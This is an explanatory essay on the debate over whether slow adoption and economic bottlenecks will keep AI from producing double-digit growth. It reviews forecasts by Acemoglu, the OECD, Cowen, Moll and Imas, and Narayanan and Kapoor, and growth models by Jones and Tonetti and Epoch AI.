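# Arguments that slow adoption and bottlenecks will limit AI's effect on economic growth

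## What the disagreement is about

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how fast the economy will grow if AI systems can do most of what skilled people do. Some expect growth of 10, 30 or even 100 percent a year, compared with the roughly 2 percent typical of rich countries. Others accept that AI is becoming very capable but expect growth to rise by a few percentage points at most, because organisations and laws change slowly and much necessary work depends on people.

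Most of this dispute is no longer about what AI can do. By late 2026, AI agents were writing software with little supervision, and in September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) cite that solution as a sign that an explosion in capabilities is "already happening", but argue that this explosion will probably not lead to double-digit growth.

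### Growth, productivity and the arithmetic of doubling

An economy's output is the value of everything it produces in a year, usually measured as gross domestic product (GDP), and growth is the yearly percentage increase in output after inflation. A rise in growth from 2 to 2.5 percent is half a percentage point, though it means the economy is growing a quarter faster. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) shows that American income per person has stayed close to a line of 2 percent growth a year since 1870. Electricity, the car and the computer all arrived during that period, so anyone forecasting 10 percent growth is predicting a break with about 150 years of experience.

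Growth compounds, so growth rates are hard to judge intuitively. At 2 percent a year income doubles in 35 years, at 2.5 percent in 28, and at 30 percent in under three. Moll and Imas therefore recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that requires. Being twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Being ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. A double-digit forecast therefore implies a very large change in income, but that doesn't show the forecast is wrong. Moll and Imas themselves say that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits.

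"Explosive growth" usually means that world output grows by at least about 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the modern rate. Davidson (2021) used that figure early on, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, and researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, adopted it. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate on the subject, adds that growth must stay at ten times the modern rate for at least a decade. Ten years at 30 percent would multiply output almost fourteenfold. No country has come close to that, not even poor countries catching up quickly with rich ones.

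Forecasters predict different quantities. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the growth in output that more workers and more machines don't explain, and it captures better methods and technology. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, usually rises by more than TFP because firms with better methods also buy more equipment. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2024 that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth.

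Most economists who expect a modest effect treat AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across most of the economy and that keeps improving. *Will AI be the next growth engine?* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives electricity, the internal-combustion engine and semiconductors as examples. According to the report, such a technology typically brings 20 to 30 years of strong growth once it is cheap and good enough, and then growth slows again.

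Those who think explosive growth is plausible see AI as different in kind from earlier technologies. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that labour is probably the only major input that an economy cannot readily scale up as it grows. A richer country can use its extra income to build factories but not workers. If AI could stand in for workers, higher output would pay for more computers, which would do more work and raise output again. Epoch AI gives about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century.

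One argument against this is the Baumol effect, the tendency of slowly improving activities to take a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. A factory worker today produces many times as much as one did a century ago, while a nurse still needs about as long to wash a patient. Goods therefore become cheaper relative to care, and households and governments spend a larger share of their money on care. An economy's growth rate is roughly the average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by what people spend on each. Suppose half of spending goes to activities growing at 20 percent a year and half to activities growing at 1 percent, so the whole economy grows at 10.5 percent. If the fast-growing half becomes so cheap that it takes only a tenth of spending, the economy grows at 2.9 percent, even though those activities are still growing at 20 percent. Cowen (2025) opens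 *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* with this effect.

### The range of predictions

Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimates in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that AI will raise TFP by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, which is near the bottom of the range. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. He took 20 percent of tasks in the American economy as exposed to AI and 23 percent of those as profitable to automate within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI saves about 27 percent of labour costs on these tasks, and a smaller share of total costs because labour is only one of the expenses. The product is 0.66 percent, down from 0.71 percent in the 2024 draft.

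The inputs come from studies of early systems, from the generation of OpenAI's GPT-4, so the figure is a poor guide to what the systems of 2026 could do. The formula is less dated. If AI affected half of all tasks and saved as much on each as Acemoglu assumed, the gain would still be only about 7 percent over ten years, or 0.7 percentage points a year. A much larger gain would also require AI to make each task far cheaper, and the method works best for small changes.

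The OECD's later estimates, from 2025, depend heavily on adoption, the decision of a person or firm to use a technology. Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) reports that in the OECD's most optimistic case, where AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and its abilities expand, AI adds up to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. With slow adoption, it adds 0.2 to 0.4 points. Even that would be noticeable, because labour productivity in the G7 countries grew by only 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023. A gain of 1.3 points would be worth about $416 billion to the United States in its first year.

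Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who is otherwise optimistic about AI, has hardly changed his estimate of its effect on growth in three years of rapid progress. In Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), he guessed that AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual American growth. According to a description of a more recent talk, carried in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he expects human bottlenecks to hold growth to about 2.5 percent, up from 2.

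Company insiders tend to give much higher numbers, several of which Moll and Imas collected. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30 percent "and beyond" in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. Their own baseline is 4 to 5 percent for the next 10 to 15 years.

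The last column of the table converts each figure into a growth rate for an economy that would otherwise grow at 2 percent. The conversion is rough because the original figures measure different things.

| Who | Date | Figure | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2025 | TFP at most 0.66 percent higher after ten years | about 2.1 percent |
| OECD, as quoted by Conversable Economist | 2025 | labour productivity growth 0.2 to 1.3 points higher | 2.2 to 3.3 percent |
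| Cowen, in the talk carried by New Savanna | 2026 | growth rises from about 2 to about 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Moll and Imas | 2026 | baseline for the next 10 to 15 years | 4 to 5 percent |
| Amodei, as quoted by Moll and Imas | 2026 | GDP growth that AI could bring | 10 to 15 percent |
| Epoch AI researchers | 2025 | threshold for explosive growth (a definition, not a forecast) | 30 percent or more |

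*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) gathers fourteen estimates published between March 2023 and September 2025. In twelve of them, AI adds less than 3 percentage points a year to growth. The other two are 18 and 30 percent. Both high figures come from models in which AI automates all work within a few decades, while the low ones mostly come from counting the tasks that existing or foreseeable tools can speed up. Many of the estimates therefore measure different things. The 30 percent figure comes from Epoch AI's model at its standard settings, and the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not personally expect growth of that size in the United States over the next ten years.

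*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and people with a record of accurate forecasting, who were asked how each of three levels of AI progress by 2030 would affect the economy. Most of their disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less came from differences over how fast AI would improve. This is better evidence about the source of the disagreement than the spread of published estimates, because the respondents were judging the same imagined systems.

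### Late effects and small effects

Two separate arguments lead people to expect modest growth from very capable AI, and writers often treat them as one. According to the diffusion argument, AI's effects will come late because diffusion is slow. Diffusion includes both the spread of a technology's use and the changes that organisations, laws and habits undergo to fit it. Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that if AI can do amazing things "but nobody uses it", it has no economic impact. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case for slow diffusion, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

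AI could become able to do much more work than people use it for. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled the tasks that AI affects separately from the extent of its use, in a set of scenarios for the American economy in 2030. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030 in the middle scenario, but people still do most knowledge work without it. GDP ends up 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI. Growth reaches 15 percent a year only in the extreme scenario, which combines far more capable systems with quick adoption. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

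The bottleneck argument is about how much AI will raise economic growth. A bottleneck is a necessary task that improves slowly and so limits total output, however cheap the other tasks become. In the strictest case, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. If AI then did half of all the work instantly and at no cost, and everyone it replaced moved to the other half, output would double and then stop rising. Spread over 15 years, that doubling is growth of 4.7 percent a year, the figure Moll and Imas calculate. For output to rise tenfold, AI would have to take over nine tenths of the work. The gains therefore stay small for a long time and become enormous only when people have almost nothing left to do. In real economies the limit is less strict, because buyers and firms can often substitute one thing for another, and the growth models differ mainly in how easy they assume this substitution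 is.

Faster adoption does not remove a bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives the example of checking AI's work. Agents can produce more and more at almost no cost, but people have to spend time confirming that the results are what was wanted. In the paper's model, firms adopt AI readily, even too readily, because competition pushes them to use output that nobody has verified. The useful part of AI's output still grows only as fast as people can check it.

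So either argument can hold without the other. Diffusion might take forty years and end in an economy where AI does everything, in which case explosive growth would still come, but late. Moll and Imas leave room for this by declining to argue about 2080 or 2100. Or every firm might adopt AI next year and find that building permits, clinical trials and care of the elderly take as long as before. Growth would then jump and settle back. Cowen's remarks to *The Economist*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), draw on both arguments. He said that as AI gets stronger, "the weaknesses of the other factors bind you" more. His list of these factors includes energy, which is clearly a bottleneck, and "institutional sluggishness", which mostly causes delay.

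*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet between people on opposite sides of this dispute. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Because growth is measured from that earlier peak, a rebound from a recession does not count. At these odds, MacAskill's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20 percent. A win for Moll and Ho would not show whether slow adoption or bottlenecks had limited growth, since either would be enough to keep it below 15 percent through 2033.

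## Evidence from past technologies and from institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor, both at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. Part I explains the delay by following an AI method from the laboratory to its economic effect.

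### Four steps and their speed limits

The first step is invention, the development of new methods such as large language models, which power chatbots. The second is innovation, which turns those methods into products. The last two are adoption and diffusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that something limits the speed of each step. Invention depends on hardware and on researchers' willingness to abandon popular ideas, and the field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades. Innovation is slow when a product has to learn from the real world. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because a computer can simulate chess exactly and losing a game does no harm. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. This took more than two decades because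 they could not safely make each round much larger than the last. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this learning in every industry or even every firm.

Adoption takes time because people have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Diffusion can take far longer because many parties often have to agree. In a 2025 newsletter guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising.

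The two maintain that their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because most of the delay comes after invention. If so, neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. They accept that many readers find the thesis almost true by definition. The existence of the steps after invention is hard to dispute, but the claim that they take decades is much stronger and rests on the historical record.

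Critics have mostly attacked the thesis by pointing to what more powerful AI could do. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, stresses the scale of the changes that superintelligent AI might bring. The blogger Scott Alexander centred his reply on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own more capable successors. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in a guide that better technical design can't remove barriers outside the AI system, but they admitted in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. Narayanan made a similar exception for a "future discontinuity" in a July 2026 keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

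That exception is hard to reconcile with the original claim. If the barriers lie outside the laboratory, self-improving AI should not remove them. If it would remove some of them, then those are problems that a capable enough AI can solve, and the speed of progress does matter.

### Electric factories and other precedents

The essay's main historical case comes from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through gears and belts. At first, owners only swapped the steam engine for an electric one, and they gained little. The large gains came after they realised that they could deliver electric power wherever they needed it and so lay out the whole factory around a production line. They also had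 to hire and train people differently and give workers more autonomy, and they learned how to do this by trial and error across many industries. Narayanan compares the failed engine swap with AI companies' talk of "drop-in replacements" for human workers.

The case shows that such a delay can happen and why, but not how long the next one will last. Electrification required heavy equipment and rebuilt factories, while much AI runs on computers that firms already own. Cowen uses the same example but doesn't expect AI to need 40 years. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk to Google DeepMind staff in July, Cowen (2026) said only that it would take more than "a year or two". Narayanan speaks of a couple of decades. Both timescales are judgements informed by history.

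Other precedents suggest shorter delays. Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist, notes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that the spread of broadband internet added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, twice what Cowen expects from AI. She also points out that China went from a poor farming society to a high-technology economy in about a quarter of a century. China could copy existing technologies and business methods from other countries, which countries at the technological frontier cannot do, but its institutions still changed faster than a generation of American factory owners did.

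People on both sides cite the Industrial Revolution. In his 2023 column, carried by Marginal Revolution, Cowen noted that British growth averaged only about 0.6 percent a year from 1760 to 1780 and 2.4 percent in its best period, from 1831 to 1873. A steel mill needed a railway, and the railway needed companies to agree on the width of the track. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then both at Epoch AI, treat the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for explosive growth in their 2023 review of the arguments, because growth rose roughly tenfold compared with earlier centuries. Both descriptions are accurate, because the proportional rise was enormous but took several generations.

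There have been so few general-purpose technologies that a typical delay is almost impossible to estimate. Unlike AI, the earlier ones could not do any of the reorganising themselves, so their history does not show how that ability would affect the delay.

### Hospitals and self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a list of about 50 uses of software to make predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of these systems still rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They argue that the main reason is safety, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee how it will fail.

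Their example of such a failure is a tool from Epic, a hospital software company, that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. The model had therefore learned partly from the diagnosis it was supposed to predict, and that information is missing when a hospital needs an early warning.

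A more powerful model trained on the same records could have picked up the same false clue. Better auditing might have prevented the mistake, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditing to improve. But because the hospitals did adopt the tool, the case is better evidence that laboratory results can mislead than that health care is slow to adopt AI.

Self-driving cars are a better test, because their record now extends well past the essay's publication. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor described an industry in which cautious companies did better. Waymo, Google's sister company, expanded carefully and led the field, while Cruise lost its licence after deploying more aggressively and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Over more than 270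 million driverless miles, its cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Even so, on November 11 California barred the cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. After an unusual failure, the regulator did not accept a much better average safety record as sufficient. This supports the claim that safety concerns limit how quickly a technology is adopted in safety-critical uses. But the city service kept running, and after two decades in development, driverless cars have since become an ordinary way to get around some American cities.

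### What later progress has overtaken

Some of the essay's evidence came from AI's weaknesses in early 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that GPT-4 had reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam but still couldn't practise law, and that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. They also described unreliability as a major barrier to useful agents, which are AI systems that carry out whole tasks on their own. Agents now write software with little supervision, so that part of the evidence is out of date. The more general warning still holds, because a high exam score doesn't measure how useful a system is at work.

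Narayanan's July keynote became outdated sooner. In it, he said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great eureka moments of human science. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came about two months later.

Automation is also slowed by the capability–reliability gap, the difference between what an AI system can do at its best and what it does dependably in use, though developers may close this gap because it is a property of the systems themselves. An agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks might handle the same 70 percent correctly every time, in which case a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which makes it nearly useless without a person checking its work. Most tests of agents record both as 70 percent. When Narayanan's team measured consistency and related qualities separately, in models released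 over about two years, it found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

Other barriers depend much less on capability. Drug trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, partly because researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients. Societies also limit experiments on people, whether in medicine or economic policy. The law also requires a person or company to be responsible when something goes wrong.

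Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. AI compresses the middle layer, which in software means writing and debugging code. Narayanan puts this at perhaps a third of the work. If AI did all of it instantly and the rest took as long as before, a team would finish in two thirds of the time and could produce 50% more in the same period.

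The other two layers probably won't stay fixed. Deciding includes drafting specifications and delivering includes testing, and a more capable agent can do more of both. Unwritten knowledge probably isn't a fixed barrier either, since an agent could pick up some of it by reading a firm's messages or questioning its staff. But no agent, however skilled, can take legal responsibility for the result, so this barrier is firmer than the sandwich as a whole.

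A long delay before AI raises economic growth would not mean a long delay before serious cyberattacks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI's effects on jobs would be slow but not that its dangers were ordinary. Replying in May, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, conceded that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

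### Cowen's half a percentage point

Cowen reaches a similar conclusion from the make-up of the economy. In 2023 he guessed that AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual growth. In February 2025 he settled on half a point, which he called "very much a guess".

TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), a machine-written summary of a July 2025 interview, mistakenly gives Cowen's figure as half a point "per quarter". That would be about two points a year, four times what he has said elsewhere. In a January 2026 interview, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), he kept to half a point a year and allowed that a full point was possible. He most recently repeated the half-point figure in a New York talk in May, reported in Lichtenberg's *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026). His reason was that government, higher education, health care and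 nonprofits make up 40 to 50 percent of the economy and will be "very slow to adjust".

Suppose that half of the economy grows at a fixed 1 percent a year. For the whole economy to grow at 10 percent, the other half must grow at 19 percent, since the average of 1 and 19 is 10. For the whole to grow at 30 percent, the other half must grow at 59 percent. The required rate would rise over time because of the Baumol effect, which reduces the fast-growing sector's share of spending. If that share fell to 40 percent, the sector would have to grow at 23.5 percent to keep total growth at 10 percent.

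This is a strong argument against double-digit growth, but Cowen's number does not follow from it. If the slow half of the economy grows at 1 percent and the whole economy grows at 2 percent, the other half already grows at 3 percent. It would only have to speed up to 4 percent for overall growth to reach 2.5 percent. If AI raised it to 9 percent, the economy would grow at 5 percent, the top of Moll and Imas's baseline, without any change in hospitals or government. Cowen must therefore also believe that AI will raise growth fairly little in the industries that are free to adopt it.

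He argues that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, regulators would still approve them at the old pace. He also uses the O-ring model from economics, in which the weakest performer sets the whole team's productivity. A basketball team with one poor defender keeps conceding points through that player, however good the other four are. As AI improves, the weakest members of a team of humans and AIs will increasingly be the humans, and much of the extra intelligence will be wasted. But the model applies only while firms keep people in those positions, and a firm that sees its staff holding back its software has a reason to reorganise.

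Cowen also observes that the rise of South Korea, China and India brought a huge amount of human talent into the world economy without raising American growth, which was higher in the 1960s. This comparison is weaker because growth might have been lower still without those people, and much of their effort went into helping their own countries catch up with richer ones.

Cowen's estimate has stayed steady, which is consistent with his view that AI's capability is not what holds growth back, but could also mean that the estimate was a guess never tied closely to data.

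### Replies about speed, competition and regulation

One objection to the electricity comparison is that AI companies can deliver software to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion", because having access to a tool doesn't mean that people use it well. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. Use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5 and made ChatGPT choose the right model automatically. People had been slow to change their habits, but a better product quickly made the change unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant release has probably made diffusion slightly faster. This example suggests the effect could be larger, at least where an awkward product is the obstacle.

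AI may also help organisations adopt it. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a hospital's records and draft the new procedures for staff. Firms would have a strong incentive to use it on the tasks that hold up the rest. Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that intense incentives should direct innovation in general towards bottlenecks. Agreements between people are harder to speed up. Cowen told the DeepMind staff that opening up data now locked away in companies and government would mean rewriting laws, which would keep people busy for a long time.

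Where old organisations refuse to change, new ones can replace them. Cowen accepts this, and in the same talk he predicted that people who throw themselves into AI will outcompete today's lawyers, consultants and financiers, or the firms that employ them. He imagined two thirds of that class losing their position over 20 to 25 years, which is still slow. Even a fast-growing newcomer takes years to become large. If it starts with 1 percent of a market and its sales rise by 50 percent a year, it will take almost ten years to reach half the market, assuming the market stays the same size. Replacement is harder in Cowen's slow half of the economy, because a new hospital or university needs official approval and a government agency usually has no competitor.

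On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the gains from automation would be so large that companies would press hard against restrictive rules, and that a country that kept such rules would fall behind others that didn't. They still list the strength of the regulatory response among the main open questions about explosive growth.

The history of self-driving cars only partly supports their answer. Competition pushed Cruise and Uber to take risks, and both lost to a more careful company. Narayanan and Kapoor add older examples, from steamboats to meatpacking, in which firms competed by cutting corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Rivalry between countries may be a stronger force, since no regulator has authority over them. Cowen expects protectionism to slow AI down but not to keep it out in the long run, because AI can do its work from abroad. That holds for legal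 research or accounting, but not for a freeway ride in California or a hospital stay in Ohio, which must take place where local rules apply.

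## What growth models show about bottlenecks

Cowen starts from sectors that are slow to change. Growth economists ask more generally how much total output can rise if machines become extremely good at some tasks but not others. Their models show fairly exactly which assumptions lead to 3 percent growth and which lead to 30 percent, but they don't settle the dispute.

### Why the models can explode

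In an ordinary growth model, firms combine workers with machines and other capital. Capital has earned about 35 percent of American business income since 1950. In the simplest textbook model with that share, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only about 27 percent, because there are too few workers to use it. If machines could do all the work themselves, doubling them would double output.

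The growth rate would then depend on how much people reinvested and how productive the machines were. Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) use typical American values in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*: investment takes 20 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and there is about 40 cents of annual output for each dollar of capital. Full automation alone would then give growth of 3 percent a year (20 percent of 40 cents, minus 5 cents), which is normal for total output. If the machines also improved by 4 percent a year, growth would start at about 7 percent, reach about 17 percent after 20 years and keep rising.

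Cheap AI workers would bring explosive growth sooner. In their review for Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that computing costs no more than it does today and that an AI worker needs about as much computation as a human brain. Under these assumptions, reinvestment in digital workers would expand the effective workforce of rich countries at double-digit rates. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the computing cost of a suitable AI worker is very uncertain.

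Trammell and Korinek reviewed several areas of growth theory and found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. The dispute over bottlenecks is mostly about what happens before machines can do everything.

### The weak-link formula

Growth economists often call a bottleneck a weak link. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that each of us has 100 million times as many transistors on the desk as people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

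The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even when the output of some tasks is infinite. If σ is 1 or above, infinite output of a single task would make total output infinite.

When σ = 0.5, the model works like average speed. Suppose a driver spends a third of a journey's time on the motorway. If the car could cover that stretch instantly, the journey would take two thirds as long, so the average speed would rise by half. It could not rise further unless the driver went faster on the other roads.

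More generally, suppose that tasks accounting for a share s of all costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Output then rises by this factor:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2 percent of the American economy, and to all cognitive work. For cognitive work, s is one third, because about two thirds of GDP goes to labour and they assume that half of this pays for work that someone could do remotely at a computer.

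| σ | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 percent | 19 percent |
| 0.5 | 2 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.75 | 6 percent | 238 percent (output 3.4 times as high) |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3. For that value, their draft reports an 18 percent gain from cognitive work, but the formula gives 19 percent, which is also the figure Conversable Economist quotes from Jones's published essay.

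The gains in the table are small partly because the calculation keeps the amount of all other work fixed, so the displaced office workers produce nothing. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 percent. Many would do the new work less well, at least at first, so the likely gain is between the table's figure and 48 percent. Jones and Tonetti treat the calculation as a warm-up for their full model, in which workers do move between tasks.

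The evidence for a low σ is indirect. A survey of studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital found an average estimate of 0.3, and some recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti regard these estimates as an upper limit for σ because firms can also automate new tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable. They also point out that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent despite an enormous increase in computing power, as would be expected if σ were low. But those computers mostly needed people to tell them what to do, so their history is weaker evidence about machines that can work out the next step themselves.

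### Seventy years of automation and two futures

A forecast also needs a rate at which machines take over tasks. No official statistic measures this, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each sector, they had it list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". According to ChatGPT's answers, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

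From this, Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. They also estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, TFP growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower. Improvements in machines that kept doing the same tasks would soon have added little to output, because the tasks still done by people would have held it back.

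These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true automation rate was half what those answers imply, the machines' minimum lead would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. The results also depend on σ. At σ = 0.5, stopping automation in 1950 would have reduced TFP growth by at least 134 percent, so productivity would have fallen.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth. In their model, output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. This raises output again. In the March 2026 draft, if automation continues on its historical pattern, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth.

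The other simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

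The fast case has since risen to 13 percent growth by 2040. That figure appears in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which responds to a later draft, and in Jones's slides for a Stanford reunion in May. The historical case rose only from 2.5 percent in the March draft to 2.6 percent in the slides. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect a mixture. The fast case already fits the present badly, because it starts with growth of more than 4 percent, about twice the actual rate.

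They measure the strength of the feedback loop with a number called Φ. Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if Φ is above 1. They approximate Φ by dividing the automation rate by 1 − σ, adding the 0.5 percent for people's own improvement, and dividing the total by the economy's initial growth rate of 3 percent. The table applies their formula to a wider range of values than they report.

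| Human tasks taken over by machines each year | Φ at σ = 0.2 | Φ at σ = 0.3 | Φ at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 percent (half the historical rate) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7 percent (the historical rate) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 percent (the computer industry's rate) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

At the historical automation rate, the eventual outcome is sensitive to small changes in σ. Jones and Tonetti's more exact value for their historical case is 0.95, which leads to growth of 19 percent a year in the very long run. With half the automation rate, long-run growth would be a little over 1 percent. At the computer industry's rate, growth eventually explodes at every σ in the table. Φ does not determine when this happens, and even when Φ is about 2, machines need roughly 40 years to take over the weak links.

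The paper offers only limited support for the view that bottlenecks will keep growth low. It makes a good case that bottlenecks delay explosive growth, but in this model they prevent it permanently only if some essential tasks always need people.

### Epoch AI's model

Epoch AI's GATE model produces much faster growth. It links progress in computing and algorithms to automation and then to the wider economy, as described in its technical paper, *GATE* (2025). Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that at the model's standard settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, while growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent.

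Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks to matter more, so they added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

GATE assumes weaker bottlenecks than Jones and Tonetti do. Its standard setting for the substitution parameter ρ is −0.65, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.61. The comparison is imperfect because Potlogea and Ho's parameter describes how labour tasks limit one another, while Jones and Tonetti's σ covers all tasks, including those automated long ago. As a rough guide, eliminating a third of all costs raises output by 87 percent at σ = 0.61, against 19 percent at 0.3. But Potlogea and Ho found that growth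 usually still accelerated greatly with much stronger bottlenecks, so σ explains only part of the gap between the two models' results.

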